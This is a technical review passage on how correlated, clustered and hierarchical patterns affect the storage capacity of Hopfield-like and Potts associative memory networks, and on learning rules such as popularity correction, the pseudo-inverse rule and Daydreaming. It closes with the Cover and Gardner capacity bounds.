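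They tested the predicted differences in a network with n = 500, M = 50, f = 0.1 and U = 0.35. Popularities followed an approximately exponential distribution, with many rare units and a few common ones. Starting from full connectivity, they lowered C in steps of 5% of n and tested every pattern ten times at each step, with different random connections each time. At a given C, the network retrieved patterns with low S_pattern and lost those with high S_pattern, with a sharp transition between them. As they removed connections, the transition moved to lower S_pattern. These patterns satisfied the theory's main assumption almost by construction, because units differed in popularity but were otherwise chosen at random.

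The result may explain why some patients with brain damage lose more knowledge of living things than of objects such as tools. If damage removes connections at random, concepts with a high S_pattern should be lost first. Kropff and Treves calculated S_pattern for 541 concepts from descriptions that psychologists had collected. Living things had higher values on average, though the two distributions overlapped. This agrees with the clinical trend, but the evidence is indirect because they did not store the concepts in a network and damage it.

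### Heavy-tailed popularity and human concepts

The capacity formula assumes that popularities vary little, since it treats the receiving unit as having average popularity. But the noise variance at unit i is proportional to a_i, so a unit active in most patterns receives about 1/f times as much as an average one. Whether this ruins recall depends on how many such units there are.

Kropff and Treves calculated capacity for two wider distributions of popularity. If popularity is distributed exponentially, very popular units are so rare that the logarithm in the formula becomes a squared logarithm and little else changes. If it follows a power law, in which the number of units with popularity a falls off only as a^(−γ), capacity is proportional to f/S_pattern, with a logarithmic correction. Because of the additional factor of f, making the code sparser would no longer increase the load that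 the network could carry, even if S_pattern stayed close to f.

The descriptions of the 541 concepts have this kind of distribution. McRae and colleagues asked many people to list the properties of familiar things, which yielded 2,526 features. With one unit per feature and one pattern per concept, an average pattern has about 15 active units, so f is about 0.006, and an average unit is active in about three patterns. Popularity follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.16.

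In *Full solution for the storage of correlated memories in an autoassociative memory*, Kropff stored these patterns in a fully connected network, using the corrected rule and scaling each pattern's contribution to allow for the different numbers of features per concept. Retrieval was good for small random subsets of the concepts and very poor for large ones. The full set is a load of only 0.21 patterns per connection, whereas the random-pattern formula would allow about 16 at this activity level. A version of the theory that included feedback through the network's loops fitted the simulations well, but the version for sparse connectivity predicted better performance than the simulations showed.

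Kropff and Treves claimed that their rule could store correlated sets of any size if C grew in proportion to M. The power-law result is compatible with that claim, but the constant of proportionality is larger by a factor of about 1/f, or 170 for these concepts before logarithmic corrections. A network with only as many units as there are features cannot have that many connections.

Kropff tried three remedies:

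- He added five new units for each concept, active in that concept and no other. The network then retrieved every pattern, at the price of more than doubling its size from 2,526 to 5,231 units.
- He removed the 40 units with the highest values of a(1 − a), which are the most popular ones here. Retrieval rose to about 80%, and he estimated that removing about 60 would bring it to 100%.
- He kept all the original units but reduced the outgoing weights of popular ones, either in proportion to 1/(a_j(1 − a_j)) or to the square root of that factor. Both versions improved retrieval substantially. He attributed about 60% of the remaining failures to a threshold that was too high for the reduced noise.

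The second remedy involves only 40 units, or 1.6% of the network, so the damage was highly concentrated. But the concepts it retrieves lack their most widely shared features. The first remedy is less artificial than it may seem, because the compilers of the descriptions left out features that too few people mentioned, and a lower cut-off would have added many rare units. The measured distribution of popularity, and therefore the predicted capacity, depends partly on how researchers decide what counts as a feature.

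### When units are not independent

Popularity correction relies on the assumption that any two units are active independently across patterns. The variance of the crosstalk is a sum over pairs of patterns and pairs of sending units, and Kropff and Treves divided it into four parts:

| Patterns in the pair | Sending units in the pair | Growth of the term |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | M/C |
| different | same | M²/C |
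| same | different | M |
| different | different | M² |

Only the first part stays constant when M and C grow together. The other three vanish, to leading order, if the rule subtracts each unit's popularity and the units are independent. If the units are correlated, these three parts may remain even with the subtraction.

In the earlier code, where each pattern consists of five fixed pairs of units, every unit has about the same popularity, so the corrected and standard rules give almost the same weights. Capacity still falls by roughly half, because the two members of a pair always contribute crosstalk together, which doubles its variance at an outside unit. At M = 7,268 and with full connectivity, a wrongly active unit is also almost certain to activate its partner, because the weight between them is about M/C ≈ 7, compared with a signal of 1 from an entire pattern.

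Human concepts presumably violate the assumption too, since things with feathers also tend to have wings. Kropff's theory ignores such associations and still fitted his simulations, so uneven popularity may account for most of the failure in that data set. The assumption is less safe for patterns that fall into tight families. The units that characterise a family are active together in all its members, and the weights between them reflect that covariance even when each unit's popularity is ordinary.

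### Correlated patterns in Potts networks

Treves and colleagues also studied correlation in Potts networks, where each unit is either silent or in one of Q active states. A unit represents a small patch of cortex that can settle into Q local patterns of activity. Two stored patterns overlap at a unit only if it is in the same active state in both. For random patterns, Kropff and Treves (2005), in *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*, found a capacity proportional to C Q²/f, with logarithmic corrections.

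Russo and Treves (2012), in *Cortical free association dynamics*, compared random, weakly correlated and strongly correlated patterns in a network with n = 600, Q = 5 and C = 90. They generated the correlated sets from underlying factors. Each factor pushed some units towards particular states in about 40% of the patterns. The factors were almost equally strong in the weakly correlated set, while a few dominated in the strongly correlated set. They used the standard learning rule, which subtracts the average popularity of a state, f/Q.

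Correlation reduced capacity markedly when the patterns were sparse, most of all in the strongly correlated set. When half or more of the units were active, it made almost no difference. These results agree in direction with the collapse in binary networks, but all the simulations used the same n and C, so they cannot show whether capacity under the standard rule would keep growing with the number of connections, which was the decisive question in the binary case.

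Boboeva, Brasselet and Treves (2018), in *The Capacity for Correlated Semantic Memories in the Cortex*, examined the problem more closely, mostly with n = 2,000, C = 200 and Q = 5. They randomly assigned each pattern several parents, which represented features of a concept, and set each unit to the state those parents favoured most strongly. They defined capacity as the load at which the network retrieved half of the patterns with at least 0.7 accuracy.

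The effect on capacity depended on how the correlations were strengthened. When each parent influenced a larger share of the patterns, the mean overlap rose and capacity fell steeply, eventually to zero. When each parent influenced more of the units in its patterns, the mean overlap stayed the same, but some pairs of patterns became much more alike than others. Capacity then fell almost linearly and remained above zero even at the maximum.

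This difference is consistent with unequal popularity. The counting argument that links mean overlap to the spread of usage also holds in a Potts network if one counts each state of each unit separately. A mean overlap above the random value f/Q therefore implies that some states occur in more patterns than others, which the standard rule does not correct for. Boboeva and colleagues derived an additional noise term proportional to M²/C times the excess in mean overlap. Subtracting each state's own popularity should remove at least part of this noise, but they left other learning rules to future work. Their theory also overestimated capacity for sparse patterns, probably because it included the rise in mean overlap but ignored the variation between pairs.

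They concluded that weak correlation lowers capacity but leaves its order of magnitude at C Q²/f, and that a network the size of the human cortex could still hold about ten million concepts. Their noise term makes this extrapolation doubtful. If the excess overlap stays fixed as the network grows, a term proportional to M²/C lets M grow only as the square root of C. The estimate holds only if the excess overlap shrinks as the number of concepts rises. In their own simulations, the number of patterns per connection fell as C increased.

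Boboeva and colleagues varied the exponential rate at which the parents' strength declined from the strongest to the weakest. Capacity was lowest at intermediate rates, where the patterns formed loose clusters. But at rates between about 0.01 and 0.5, a network loaded beyond its capacity still settled into states that carried up to about a fifth of the information in the cued pattern. The network could no longer retrieve the individual pattern, but it often reached a state resembling one of the strong parents, and so still distinguished between clusters. For a small sample of 60 nouns, Boboeva and colleagues estimated a decay rate of 0.078, within this range.

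## Clustered and hierarchical patterns

An overloaded network may find the right cluster but not the right example within it, as the Potts networks often did. This is a failure if the task is to recall particular examples, but not if it is to recognise their category. Clustered patterns therefore have two storage capacities, one for examples and one for categories. As clusters grow, the capacity for examples can fall while the capacity for categories rises.

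### Archetypes, trees and shared features

Most of the recent theory uses units with values +1 and −1 and starts from random patterns, called archetypes, that the network never receives. The network instead stores M = As examples, s for each of the A archetypes. In each example, every unit independently matches the archetype with probability (1 + r)/2. The quality r is 1 for perfect copies and 0 for examples unrelated to the archetype. Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, say that a network generalises if it forms attractors, stable states to which nearby states return, that resemble the archetype more than any single example.

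The overlap between two such patterns is the average product of their values, the quantity q used earlier for Hopfield networks. An example has an overlap of r with its archetype and r² with another example of the same archetype. Every unit is +1 in about half of the patterns, so all units are about equally popular. Correcting for popularity, which restored capacity in the networks of Kropff and Treves, therefore has no effect here.

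Repeating the procedure produces a tree. For example, a top pattern might have two branch patterns, each with two examples. If every child copies 90% of its parent's units and reverses the rest, r = 0.8 at both levels. The overlap of two patterns is the product of the r values along the path between them.

| Pair of patterns | Overlap | Units that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Example and its branch pattern | 0.8 | 90% |
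| Two examples in the same branch | 0.8² = 0.64 | 82% |
| Two examples in different branches | 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 | 70% |
| Two examples from different trees | about 0 | 50% |

Any three examples from this tree have overlaps of 0.64, 0.41 and 0.41. In every such tree, the two smallest of the three overlaps are equal on average, a property physicists call ultrametricity.

Sparse patterns can also form trees. Each child keeps a fraction g of its parent's active units and adds others at random to keep its activity level at f. Two siblings then share about g²k active units, where k is the number of active units per pattern. In the earlier network of 1,024 units with k = 10, setting g = 0.8 gives about 6.4 shared units within a branch and 4.1 between branches, compared with 0.1 for random patterns.

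Patterns can also be related without belonging to separate families. In *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) built every pattern from the same D hidden features, each a random list of +1s and −1s over the n units. They added up the features with random weights and took the sign of the total at each unit. The fewer the features, the more strongly patterns resemble one another or sign-flipped versions of one another. By direct calculation, the variance of the overlap between two patterns is about 1/n + 0.41/D. With D = 0.03n, typical overlaps are nearly four times as large as for independent patterns.

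### How a Hebbian sum changes a family

Take nine units and an archetype in which all of them are +1. Store three examples, with unit 1 reversed in the first, unit 2 in the second and unit 3 in the third. Each example adds the product of two units' values to the weight between them, which gives these totals:

- 3 between any two of units 4 to 9, which have the same value in every example;
- 1 between one of those units and one of units 1 to 3;
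- −1 between any two of units 1 to 3.

When the network starts in the first example, where unit 1 is −1 and every other unit is +1, unit 1 receives +1 from each of units 4 to 9 and −1 from each of units 2 and 3. The total is +4, so unit 1 switches to +1 and the first example is lost. The network is now in the archetype, which it never stored. This state is stable, because units 1 to 3 each receive +4 and the others each receive +18. The strongest weights join the units that have the same value in every example, and the weights from those units to units 1 to 3 have the wrong sign to preserve each example's exception.

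The same happens in larger families. In the state of one example, that example contributes 1 to each unit's input, in the direction of the unit's current value. Each of the s − 1 siblings has an overlap of r² with this state, so it contributes its own value at the unit multiplied by r². That value equals r times the archetype's value on average. The family's total input, measured in the direction of the unit's current value, is therefore on average

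- 1 + (s − 1)r³ at units where the example agrees with the archetype;
- 1 − (s − 1)r³ at units where it differs.

The siblings strengthen the units that the example shares with the archetype and weaken, by the same amount, the units that distinguish it. The distinguishing units reverse, on average, once (s − 1)r³ exceeds 1. Examples that resemble each other closely are harder to keep apart, because reversal takes only three examples at r = 0.8 but more than nine at r = 0.5.

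The archetype starts to dominate while the examples are still attractors. Recall in these networks never raises a quantity called the energy, so attractors lie at its local minima. Apart from constants, the energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps between the current state and all the stored patterns. A family contributes 1 + (s − 1)r⁴ to this sum when the network is in one of its examples and sr² when the network is in the archetype, so the archetype has the lower energy once s exceeds 1 + 1/r², which is five examples at r = 0.5. This agrees with the sequence in *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks* (2021). With few examples, each has its own minimum. Past a threshold, deeper minima appear closer to the archetypes, and the examples remain only as shallower minima that become less stable as more examples are added.

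The same calculation applies one level up in a tree. If a top pattern has b branches of quality r, each with the same number of examples, the other branches reverse the units that distinguish a branch pattern once (b − 1)r³ exceeds 1. At r = 0.8, two branches remain distinct, but three are just past the limit. A plain Hebbian sum over a large tree can therefore lose the examples first and then the subcategories, leaving only the broadest category.

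### Capacity for examples and capacity for categories

These calculations leave out crosstalk from other families, which would have a variance of about M/n if all the patterns were independent. But two siblings tend to have the same value at the receiving unit and similar overlaps with the current state. Their contributions have a covariance of r² × r²/n, so the total variance becomes

(M/n) × (1 + (s − 1)r⁴).

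This makes individual examples harder to retrieve. With three examples per archetype and r = 0.5, crosstalk variance rises by 12.5% and the average signal at the distinguishing units falls from 1 to 0.75. Those units reach a given error rate at no more than half the load that independent patterns allow. Benedetti and colleagues likewise describe the overlaps between examples as interference that sharply reduces the capacity of the standard Hopfield network.

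For categories, the signal grows with family size as well. In the archetype's state, its own examples contribute sr² to each unit on average. Comparing this signal with the crosstalk shows that A families are about as hard to store as A(1 + (1 − r⁴)/(sr⁴)) independent patterns. The standard limit of 0.138n then becomes

A/n ≈ 0.138 / (1 + (1 − r⁴)/(sr⁴)).

With n = 1,000, r = 0.5 and s = 20, the estimate is 79 archetypes, for which the network stores 1,580 examples. That is more than eleven times the limit for independent patterns, and the network is unlikely to recall any individual example. As s increases, the number of archetypes approaches 138 and the number of examples has no upper limit. Whether recall fails at a load above 0.138 therefore depends on how many families the patterns form and on whether the task is to recall the archetypes or the individual examples.

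The examples also limit how accurately a network can recover the archetype. Without other information, the best guess for each unit is the majority value among the examples. With 20 examples, that guess is wrong for about 1% of units at r = 0.5 and about 9% at r = 0.3. Adding units doesn't reduce this error rate.

### Predicting when a network recovers the archetype

*Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) derives a more careful estimate of category capacity. The method finds the lowest energy among all states at a given distance from the archetype to determine whether there is a minimum nearby where recall would stop. A probabilistic comparison replaces the hard search over states with a simpler calculation. The resulting estimate is the first in a series of increasingly accurate approximations. Stojnic expects the later ones to change it little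 because they hardly alter the result for independent patterns.

Solving Stojnic's equations for n = 1,000 gives these numbers of recoverable archetypes:

| Quality r | 20 examples each | 100 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 121 |
| 0.8 | 128 | 136 |
| 1 | 138 | 138 |

The simple formula is within about 7% of these values except at r = 0.3 with 100 examples, where it gives 62. Extra examples help most when their quality is low. If all the examples are perfect copies, extra ones add nothing, and Stojnic's theory gives the classical limit of 0.1379.

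Agliari, Duarte Mourão and colleagues (2026) made an earlier estimate in *Spectral criteria for generalization in unsupervised Hebbian nets*. They studied the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, which measure how strongly the network amplifies particular patterns of activity. If the examples are numerous and accurate enough, the eigenvalues split into two groups, and the upper group has one eigenvalue for each archetype. If the groups merge, the network no longer amplifies the archetypes more than the noise.

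Agliari and colleagues compared this criterion with simulations of 1,000-unit networks, each started from a stored example with about 5% of its units reversed. When there were fewer examples than units, the eigenvalue split predicted well whether the network would move to the archetype. When there were more examples than units, the network could not recall individual examples, and it recovered archetypes in only part of the region where the eigenvalues split. The split is therefore necessary for recovery under the plain Hebbian rule but does not guarantee it. A modified rule made recovery possible in most of the remaining region.

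Stojnic simulated this second case with 1,000 units and 2,000 examples, starting from an overlap of 0.95 with the archetype. The values below, calculated from the equations in the two papers, are the lowest quality at which each theory predicts recovery.

| Examples per archetype | Archetypes | Lowest r, eigenvalue criterion | Lowest r, Stojnic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 133 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
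| 50 | 40 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Stojnic reports that the new estimate follows the simulations fairly closely over the whole range of r, and that the eigenvalue criterion is an excellent approximation when r is low. The table supports this for the required quality, but the criterion is still far off in predicting how many archetypes the network can hold. At r = 0.19 with 100 examples per archetype, it allows more than 30 archetypes, whereas Stojnic's equations allow 20. At r = 1, the eigenvalues stay separate up to a load of one archetype per unit, about seven times the true limit.

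These simulations cover one network size and use a pairwise Hebbian rule. They start close to the target, so they show that a stable state exists near the archetype but not how poor a cue the network could correct. In one demonstration in *Dense Hebbian neural networks* (2022), a network with four-unit connections recovered an archetype that a pairwise network failed to reconstruct, with 36 archetypes and 80 examples of each at r = 0.375.

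### Mixed states in sparse networks

An archetype-like attractor is a special case of a mixed state, a stable state that combines several stored patterns. For ±1 units, the natural combination is the majority value at each unit. A family of sparse patterns can be combined in several ways. The OR state contains every unit active in at least one member, the AND state contains only units active in all members, and other states contain units active in at least two members, at least three, and so on.

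Independent sparse patterns share almost no active units, so their AND and majority states are nearly empty, and only the OR state keeps a useful signal as f approaches zero. But siblings in a family share a fixed proportion of their active units however sparse they are. With three siblings and g = 0.5, the majority state contains 37.5% of each sibling's active units and the AND state contains 12.5%. Crosstalk shrinks with f because fewer units send signals. The capacity for every kind of mixed state therefore grows as 1/(f ln(1/f)), the same scaling as for random patterns. Any fixed correlation above zero produces this scaling, though a weak one gives a small signal and a small constant of proportionality.

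At a fixed activity level, stronger correlation raises the capacity for mixed states of the whole family and lowers it for mixed states of only some members. This makes sense because when members are nearly identical, a combination of three out of four hardly differs from a combination of all four. The activity threshold determines which mixed state the network settles into, so the same weights can yield either what all members of a family share or everything any of them contains.

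Mixed states can also favour some members over others. Benedetti and colleagues studied families of four examples under a learning rule that corrects for the expected correlation between siblings. In theory and in simulations with up to 8,192 units, some attractors resembled all four examples equally, some resembled one more than the rest, and some left one out. All had nearly the same overlap with the archetype, so measuring only that overlap would miss these differences.

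### Recalling both examples and categories

Kang and Toyoizumi (2023), in *A Hopfield-like network with complementary encodings of memories*, designed a network that keeps both examples and categories by storing each memory in two forms, a sparse pattern independent of all the others and a dense pattern with half of its units active. The dense pattern has a correlation of c with a hidden pattern for its concept and c² with other examples of that concept. The network stores a weighted sum of the two forms by a Hebbian rule. The design follows the anatomy of the hippocampus, where area CA3 receives sparse, dissimilar signals by one route and denser, more similar signals by another.

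A high activity threshold during recall favours sparse patterns, and a low one favours dense patterns. As the number of examples per concept grows, the network first loses the dense examples and later becomes able to recall the dense concept. It can still recall the independent sparse examples up to a much higher number of examples per concept. If there are few enough concepts, the network can recall sparse examples and dense concepts over some of the same range, so it can retrieve either a particular example or its concept from the same weights.

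The dense patterns still interfere with the sparse ones. Kang and Toyoizumi found that the capacity for sparse examples satisfies, in order of magnitude,

(M/n) × (1 + sκ⁴) ∝ f / (Γ⁴ ln(1/f)).

Here κ² is the correlation between the combined forms of two examples of the same concept, and Γ² is the variance of the combined form at each unit. The bracketed factor is almost the same as the one for crosstalk between families, with κ in place of r. While sκ⁴ is small, the limit applies to the total number of examples, however they are divided among concepts. Once sκ⁴ is well above one, the maximum total falls in inverse proportion to s. In their main setting, the sparse form has an activity level of 0.01 and four times the weight of the dense form. If c = 0.4, the change between these two regimes comes at about 100 examples per concept.

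The first form can also be too sparse. In an ordinary sparse network, capacity keeps rising as f falls. Here the dense patterns add crosstalk that does not shrink with f, so the signal from very sparse patterns is too weak to overcome it. With the same weights and a small c, the formula gives a best activity level of about 0.03.

In *Attention over noisy examples*, Alemanno (2026) found that the exponential Hopfield network can also retrieve either examples or archetypes, depending on its temperature. The network compares the cue with every stored example and averages the examples using weights that rise exponentially with similarity. The temperature sets how strongly this average favours the closest match. At low temperature, the network returns the closest example. At intermediate temperatures, it pools the examples of the correct family and recovers the archetype as well as their majority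 vote allows. At high temperature, crosstalk hides the archetype. The intermediate range widens in proportion to the square root of the network's size.

On the image datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, however, accuracy was highest at temperatures where the network memorised individual examples. This may be because a category such as shoes or handwritten 4s contains several distinct styles, rather than noisy copies of one archetype, and averaging across styles discards information that the closest example retains. Results for archetype models may therefore overstate how well pooling works on natural categories.

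### When shared features become attractors

In the model of Negri and colleagues, patterns all draw on the same D features rather than on separate archetypes. With few patterns, the network behaves like an ordinary memory with reduced capacity. It can store up to 0.138n patterns when there are very many features, and this limit falls towards zero as D/n does. Above the limit, the attractors are unrelated to either the patterns or the features. But if D is below about 0.138n and the number of patterns keeps rising, the features become attractors.

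The reason is that adding up enough patterns reproduces the weights that would result from storing the features directly. Let f_ki be the value of feature k at unit i. Before the network takes signs, the totals at units i and j have a correlation across patterns of

ρ_ij = (1/D) Σ_k f_ki f_kj.

The average product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ_ij, or about (2/π)ρ_ij when the correlation is small. The Hebbian weight between the two units therefore approaches a constant times the sum of f_ki f_kj over the features. A Hopfield network that stores D independent patterns has the same weights, so the familiar limit of 0.138n applies here to the number of features. The match is exact only with infinitely many patterns, so the number of patterns needed grows without bound as D approaches 0.138n. Simulations at D = 0.03n agreed well with the predicted transition.

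Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, simulated the same network with 32,000 units at still higher loads. Stored examples, which had become unstable when the load first exceeded capacity, became stable again, and new combinations of the same features became stable at about the same load. Once the features are attractors, combinations of them, called mixed states, can also be stable. A stored example's stability at such a load is therefore not evidence that the network has memorized that particular example.

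The number of features, D, that allows this depends on the number, L, that each example combines. The noise from the other features, relative to the signal, is of order √(LD/n). If L is small and fixed, D can grow in proportion to n. If every example uses all D features, the noise is of order D/√n, so D can grow only as √n. The simulations showed both scalings. Examples that combined more features also required more stored patterns before they became stable.

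In both studies, the simulations started the network in the state being tested and checked whether it stayed there. Kalaj and colleagues note that a network started at random almost always settles into a state unrelated to any feature, and that there is no known way to find the features without prior information about them. Although the weights store the features, the network recalls one only when it starts in a state that already resembles it.

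## Learning rules that remove or exploit correlation

A plain Hebbian network starts to lose individual examples when it stores three or more that each match an archetype at 90% of units. The examples may be too alike for any network to keep apart, or the Hebbian rule may be the cause. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* lists both the statistics of the data and the learning rule among the factors that set a network's capacity. One way to separate their effects is to keep the patterns and change the rule. Another is to calculate what the best possible weights could achieve.

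Subtracting each unit's popularity restored the capacity of Kropff and Treves's networks, so in that case the learning rule had caused the limit. Families of patterns in which all units are equally popular need a rule that accounts for the overlaps between patterns.

### The pseudo-inverse rule

Crosstalk in a Hopfield network comes from the overlaps q(μ, m) between patterns μ and m. The pseudo-inverse rule puts all these overlaps into an M × M matrix Q and builds the inverse of Q into the weights:

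J_ij = (1/n) Σ_μν x_i^μ (Q⁻¹)_μν x_j^ν.

When the network is in pattern m, summing the inputs from all units j turns the last factor into Q_νm. Multiplying Q⁻¹ by Q gives the identity matrix, so every term cancels except x_i^m. Each unit receives exactly its correct value, however strongly the patterns overlap. If the patterns do not overlap, Q is the identity and the rule reduces to the Hebbian one. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025), which presents the version by Kanter and Sompolinsky, interprets Q⁻¹ as a correction for patterns that are not at right angles to each other.

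With two patterns of overlap q, the weights have a simple form. Let s_i be the sum of unit i's two values and d_i their difference. Then

J_ij = (1/2n) [s_i s_j/(1 + q) + d_i d_j/(1 − q)].

The Hebbian weights are the pseudo-inverse weights without the two denominators. For siblings with q = 0.64, the pseudo-inverse rule multiplies the shared part by 0.61 and the difference, which the Hebbian sum loses, by 2.8.

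In the earlier nine-unit network, the three examples differ from an all-positive archetype at units 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the Hebbian rule switches unit 1 to the wrong value in the first example. Under the pseudo-inverse rule, unit 1 correctly receives −1 in that example. Without its connection to itself it receives −0.32, which still has the correct sign. The archetype was stable under the Hebbian rule, but it is not stable under the pseudo-inverse rule without self-connections. If the network starts there and updates one unit at a time, the first of units 1 to 3 to update will switch, and the network will settle in the corresponding example.

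### Linear independence and noisy cues

Q has an inverse only if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. The inputs are linear in the network's state, so a weighted sum of patterns produces the same weighted sum of their inputs. The inputs for the other patterns therefore determine the input for a dependent one. In auto-association, this input is correct, and a generalised inverse that ignores the zero eigenvalues of Q still works. If each pattern must instead produce an unrelated answer, the input will usually be wrong.

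Independence also limits the number of patterns to n. *Storing Cycles in Hopfield-type Networks with Pseudoinverse Learning Rule* (2013) uses the fact that the weight matrix is a projection, with eigenvalues of 0 or 1. This matrix leaves every linear combination of the stored patterns unchanged and removes everything else from the state. With n independent patterns, it removes nothing, so each unit copies its own value, every state is stable, and the network cannot correct any error.

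Error correction weakens well before that point. The self-connections J_ii average M/n, because the eigenvalues of the matrix sum to M. If one unit in a cue is wrong, the input towards its correct value is 1 − 2M/n on average, so above n/2 patterns the unit's self-connection keeps it wrong. Without self-connections, the input is 1 − M/n, which stays positive up to n patterns, but other wrong units in the cue add noise. For independent patterns and a cue with 10% of units wrong, a direct estimate gives 2% wrong after one update at M = 0.3n, 9% at M = 0.5n and 33% at M = 0.9n.

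Correlation makes some units more vulnerable to noise than others. In the nine-unit example, the six units that never vary each receive an input of 0.84 from the rest of the network, while a unit that distinguishes one example receives only 0.32. The rule stores exceptions correctly, but a noisy cue can easily erase them.

The rule is also non-local, because setting a weight requires information that is not available at that connection. A Hebbian weight depends only on the activity of the two units it connects, but Q⁻¹ depends on every unit in every pattern, and storing one more pattern changes all the weights. Serricchio et al. (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, describe this non-locality as the drawback of storing correlated examples without error.

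### Reaching similar weights with local rules

A network can learn the pseudo-inverse weights through local updates over repeated presentations of the patterns. Each presentation changes J_ij in proportion to (x_i − h_i)x_j, where h_i is the current input to unit i. The update is local because the sending unit's activity and the receiving unit's error are both available at the connection. If the weights start at zero, the steps are small and the patterns are linearly independent, the weights converge to the pseudo-inverse solution. Errors drive gradient descent in the same way, which also shapes the codewords of trained networks.

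Similar patterns take longer to learn. For two patterns with overlap q, the error in their difference shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − q, so a pair with overlap 0.99 needs about 36 times as many repetitions as a pair with overlap 0.64. The network must also keep training on all the old patterns while it learns a new one, or it will overwrite them.

In *Autonomous retrieval for continuous learning in associative memory networks*, Saighi and Rozenberg (2025) proposed that a network could supply the old patterns itself. Their network has units with graded activity and stores patterns with an error-driven rule based on work by Diederich and Opper. To recover them, the network starts in a neutral state and settles into one of the stored patterns. Each unit active in that pattern then inhibits itself slightly more strongly, which makes the network less likely to settle there again. The network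 returns to the neutral state and repeats the process until it has visited every pattern. It can then relearn the whole set with a new pattern added. A version with inhibitory connections between units behaved similarly.

In one simulation, a network of 60 units recovered all five of its stored random patterns, but with 16 patterns it mostly settled into states it had never stored. Saighi and Rozenberg also tested families in which each pattern copied a parent but took random values at a fraction 1 − r of its units, so r has the same meaning as in the archetype models. Recovery worked best at r = 0.5, better than for independent patterns. At r = 0.9, it succeeded only when the network held very few patterns. Saighi and Rozenberg suggest that moderate correlation helps because the patterns' shared part pulls the network from the neutral state towards the region that contains them all.

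These simulations tested how well a network recovers a set it has already learned. Repeated cycles could be less reliable, because any false memory the network recovered would join the training set for the next cycle.

Serricchio et al. argue that earlier alternatives to the Hebbian rule either need non-local terms or lose their ability to correct noisy cues if training continues too long. Their own rule, Daydreaming, adds a Hebbian term for a stored example and subtracts one for a state that the network reaches from a random start. The weights stop changing, on average, when the average product of every pair of units is the same in the stored examples as in the states reached from random starts. The network thus adjusts to correlations without inverting Q, and Serricchio et al. stress that training can continue indefinitely. *Daydreaming algorithm for Biased Patterns* (2026) applies the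 approach to patterns in which one of the two values is more common.

### How many patterns any weights could store

In 1965, Thomas Cover studied a single unit with n adjustable weights and a threshold of zero. It receives M input patterns, each with a label for whether the unit should be active or silent. Cover counted how many of the 2^M possible sets of labels the unit can learn.

Let L(M, n) be that number. When another input arrives, each learnable set of labels can be extended in at least one way. It can be extended in both ways only if some suitable weights put the new input exactly at the threshold. That condition removes one degree of freedom from the weights, so it holds for L(M, n − 1) of the sets. Hence

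L(M + 1, n) = L(M, n) + L(M, n − 1),

which gives L(M, n) = 2 Σ C(M − 1, j), where j runs from 0 to n − 1 and C is the binomial coefficient. With n = 2, for example, a unit can learn 8 of the 16 ways to label four inputs. At M = 2n, the share is always exactly one half. The transition is sharp in large networks. With n = 1,000, a unit can learn 99% of all labellings for 1,900 inputs but only 1.5% for 2,100.

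The count requires only that the input patterns be in general position, meaning that any n of them are linearly independent. Patterns that agree at 99% of units can satisfy this, so the limit of about 2n random labels applies to correlated and independent patterns alike. The lower limits of Hebbian networks must therefore come from the learning rule. The pseudo-inverse rule can store at most n patterns because it fixes the exact value of a unit's total input for each pattern, which takes one equation per pattern. A threshold unit needs only the correct sign, which it gets by chance for half the patterns.

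### More patterns, less information in each

Cover's limit assumes that both labels are equally common. In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner calculated the maximum load for biased patterns, where each unit is active with probability f. Imagine a unit with random weights and a threshold t standard deviations above its mean input. In some patterns its input falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The maximum load is one divided by the average squared size of these misses:

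n/M = f E[(z + t)₊²] + (1 − f) E[(z − t)₊²].

Here z is a standard normal variable, E is the average over z, (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero, and t is the threshold that maximizes M. If f = 1/2, t is zero, the average squared miss is one half, and M = 2n, which agrees with Cover. The table gives the solutions for 1,000 units.

| Activity level f | Best t | Patterns | Bits per pattern | Total bits (millions) |
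|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 3,910 | 469 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.72 | 19,200 | 81 | 1.6 |

The number of patterns rises almost tenfold from the first row to the last, while the stored information falls by more than a fifth. Most of a sparse pattern's labels are "silent", and raising the threshold gets most of these right without adjusting individual weights. As f approaches zero, the stored information falls to 0.72 bits per connection. The covariance rule reaches the same figure, so no other rule can do better for independent patterns in this limit.

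At moderate sizes, there is still room to increase capacity. For the earlier network with 1,024 units and f ≈ 0.0098, Gardner's formula allows about 20,000 patterns, compared with 11,300 by the Hebbian formula and 7,268 for the Willshaw network. At capacity, each unit would take part in about 195 patterns on average, instead of 111 or 71. Predicted unit reuse therefore depends on the learning rule even for random patterns.

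The table also applies to a family of similar patterns. If every example matches an archetype at 90% of units, relabeling each unit's value as "agrees" or "disagrees" with the archetype turns the examples into patterns with f = 0.1. With the best weights, a network of 1,000 units could make 3,910 such examples stable, almost twice the limit for independent patterns, although the plain Hebbian rule starts losing examples when three are stored. Each example adds only 469 bits to what the archetype specifies, so the total information is 8% lower than for independent patterns.

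### Stable patterns can still be hard to recall

When units are correlated, keeping patterns stable can be much easier than repairing damaged cues. The earlier code built from 512 fixed pairs of units is an extreme case. If each unit copies its partner, every possible pattern in the code is stable. But these weights contain no information about which patterns the network was supposed to store, and the network cannot recover a pair if the cue omits both units.

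This is why self-recall differs from learning random labels. In self-recall, a unit's label is its own value in the pattern, which may be predictable from the other units. Correlation can therefore make patterns easy to stabilize without the network storing much.

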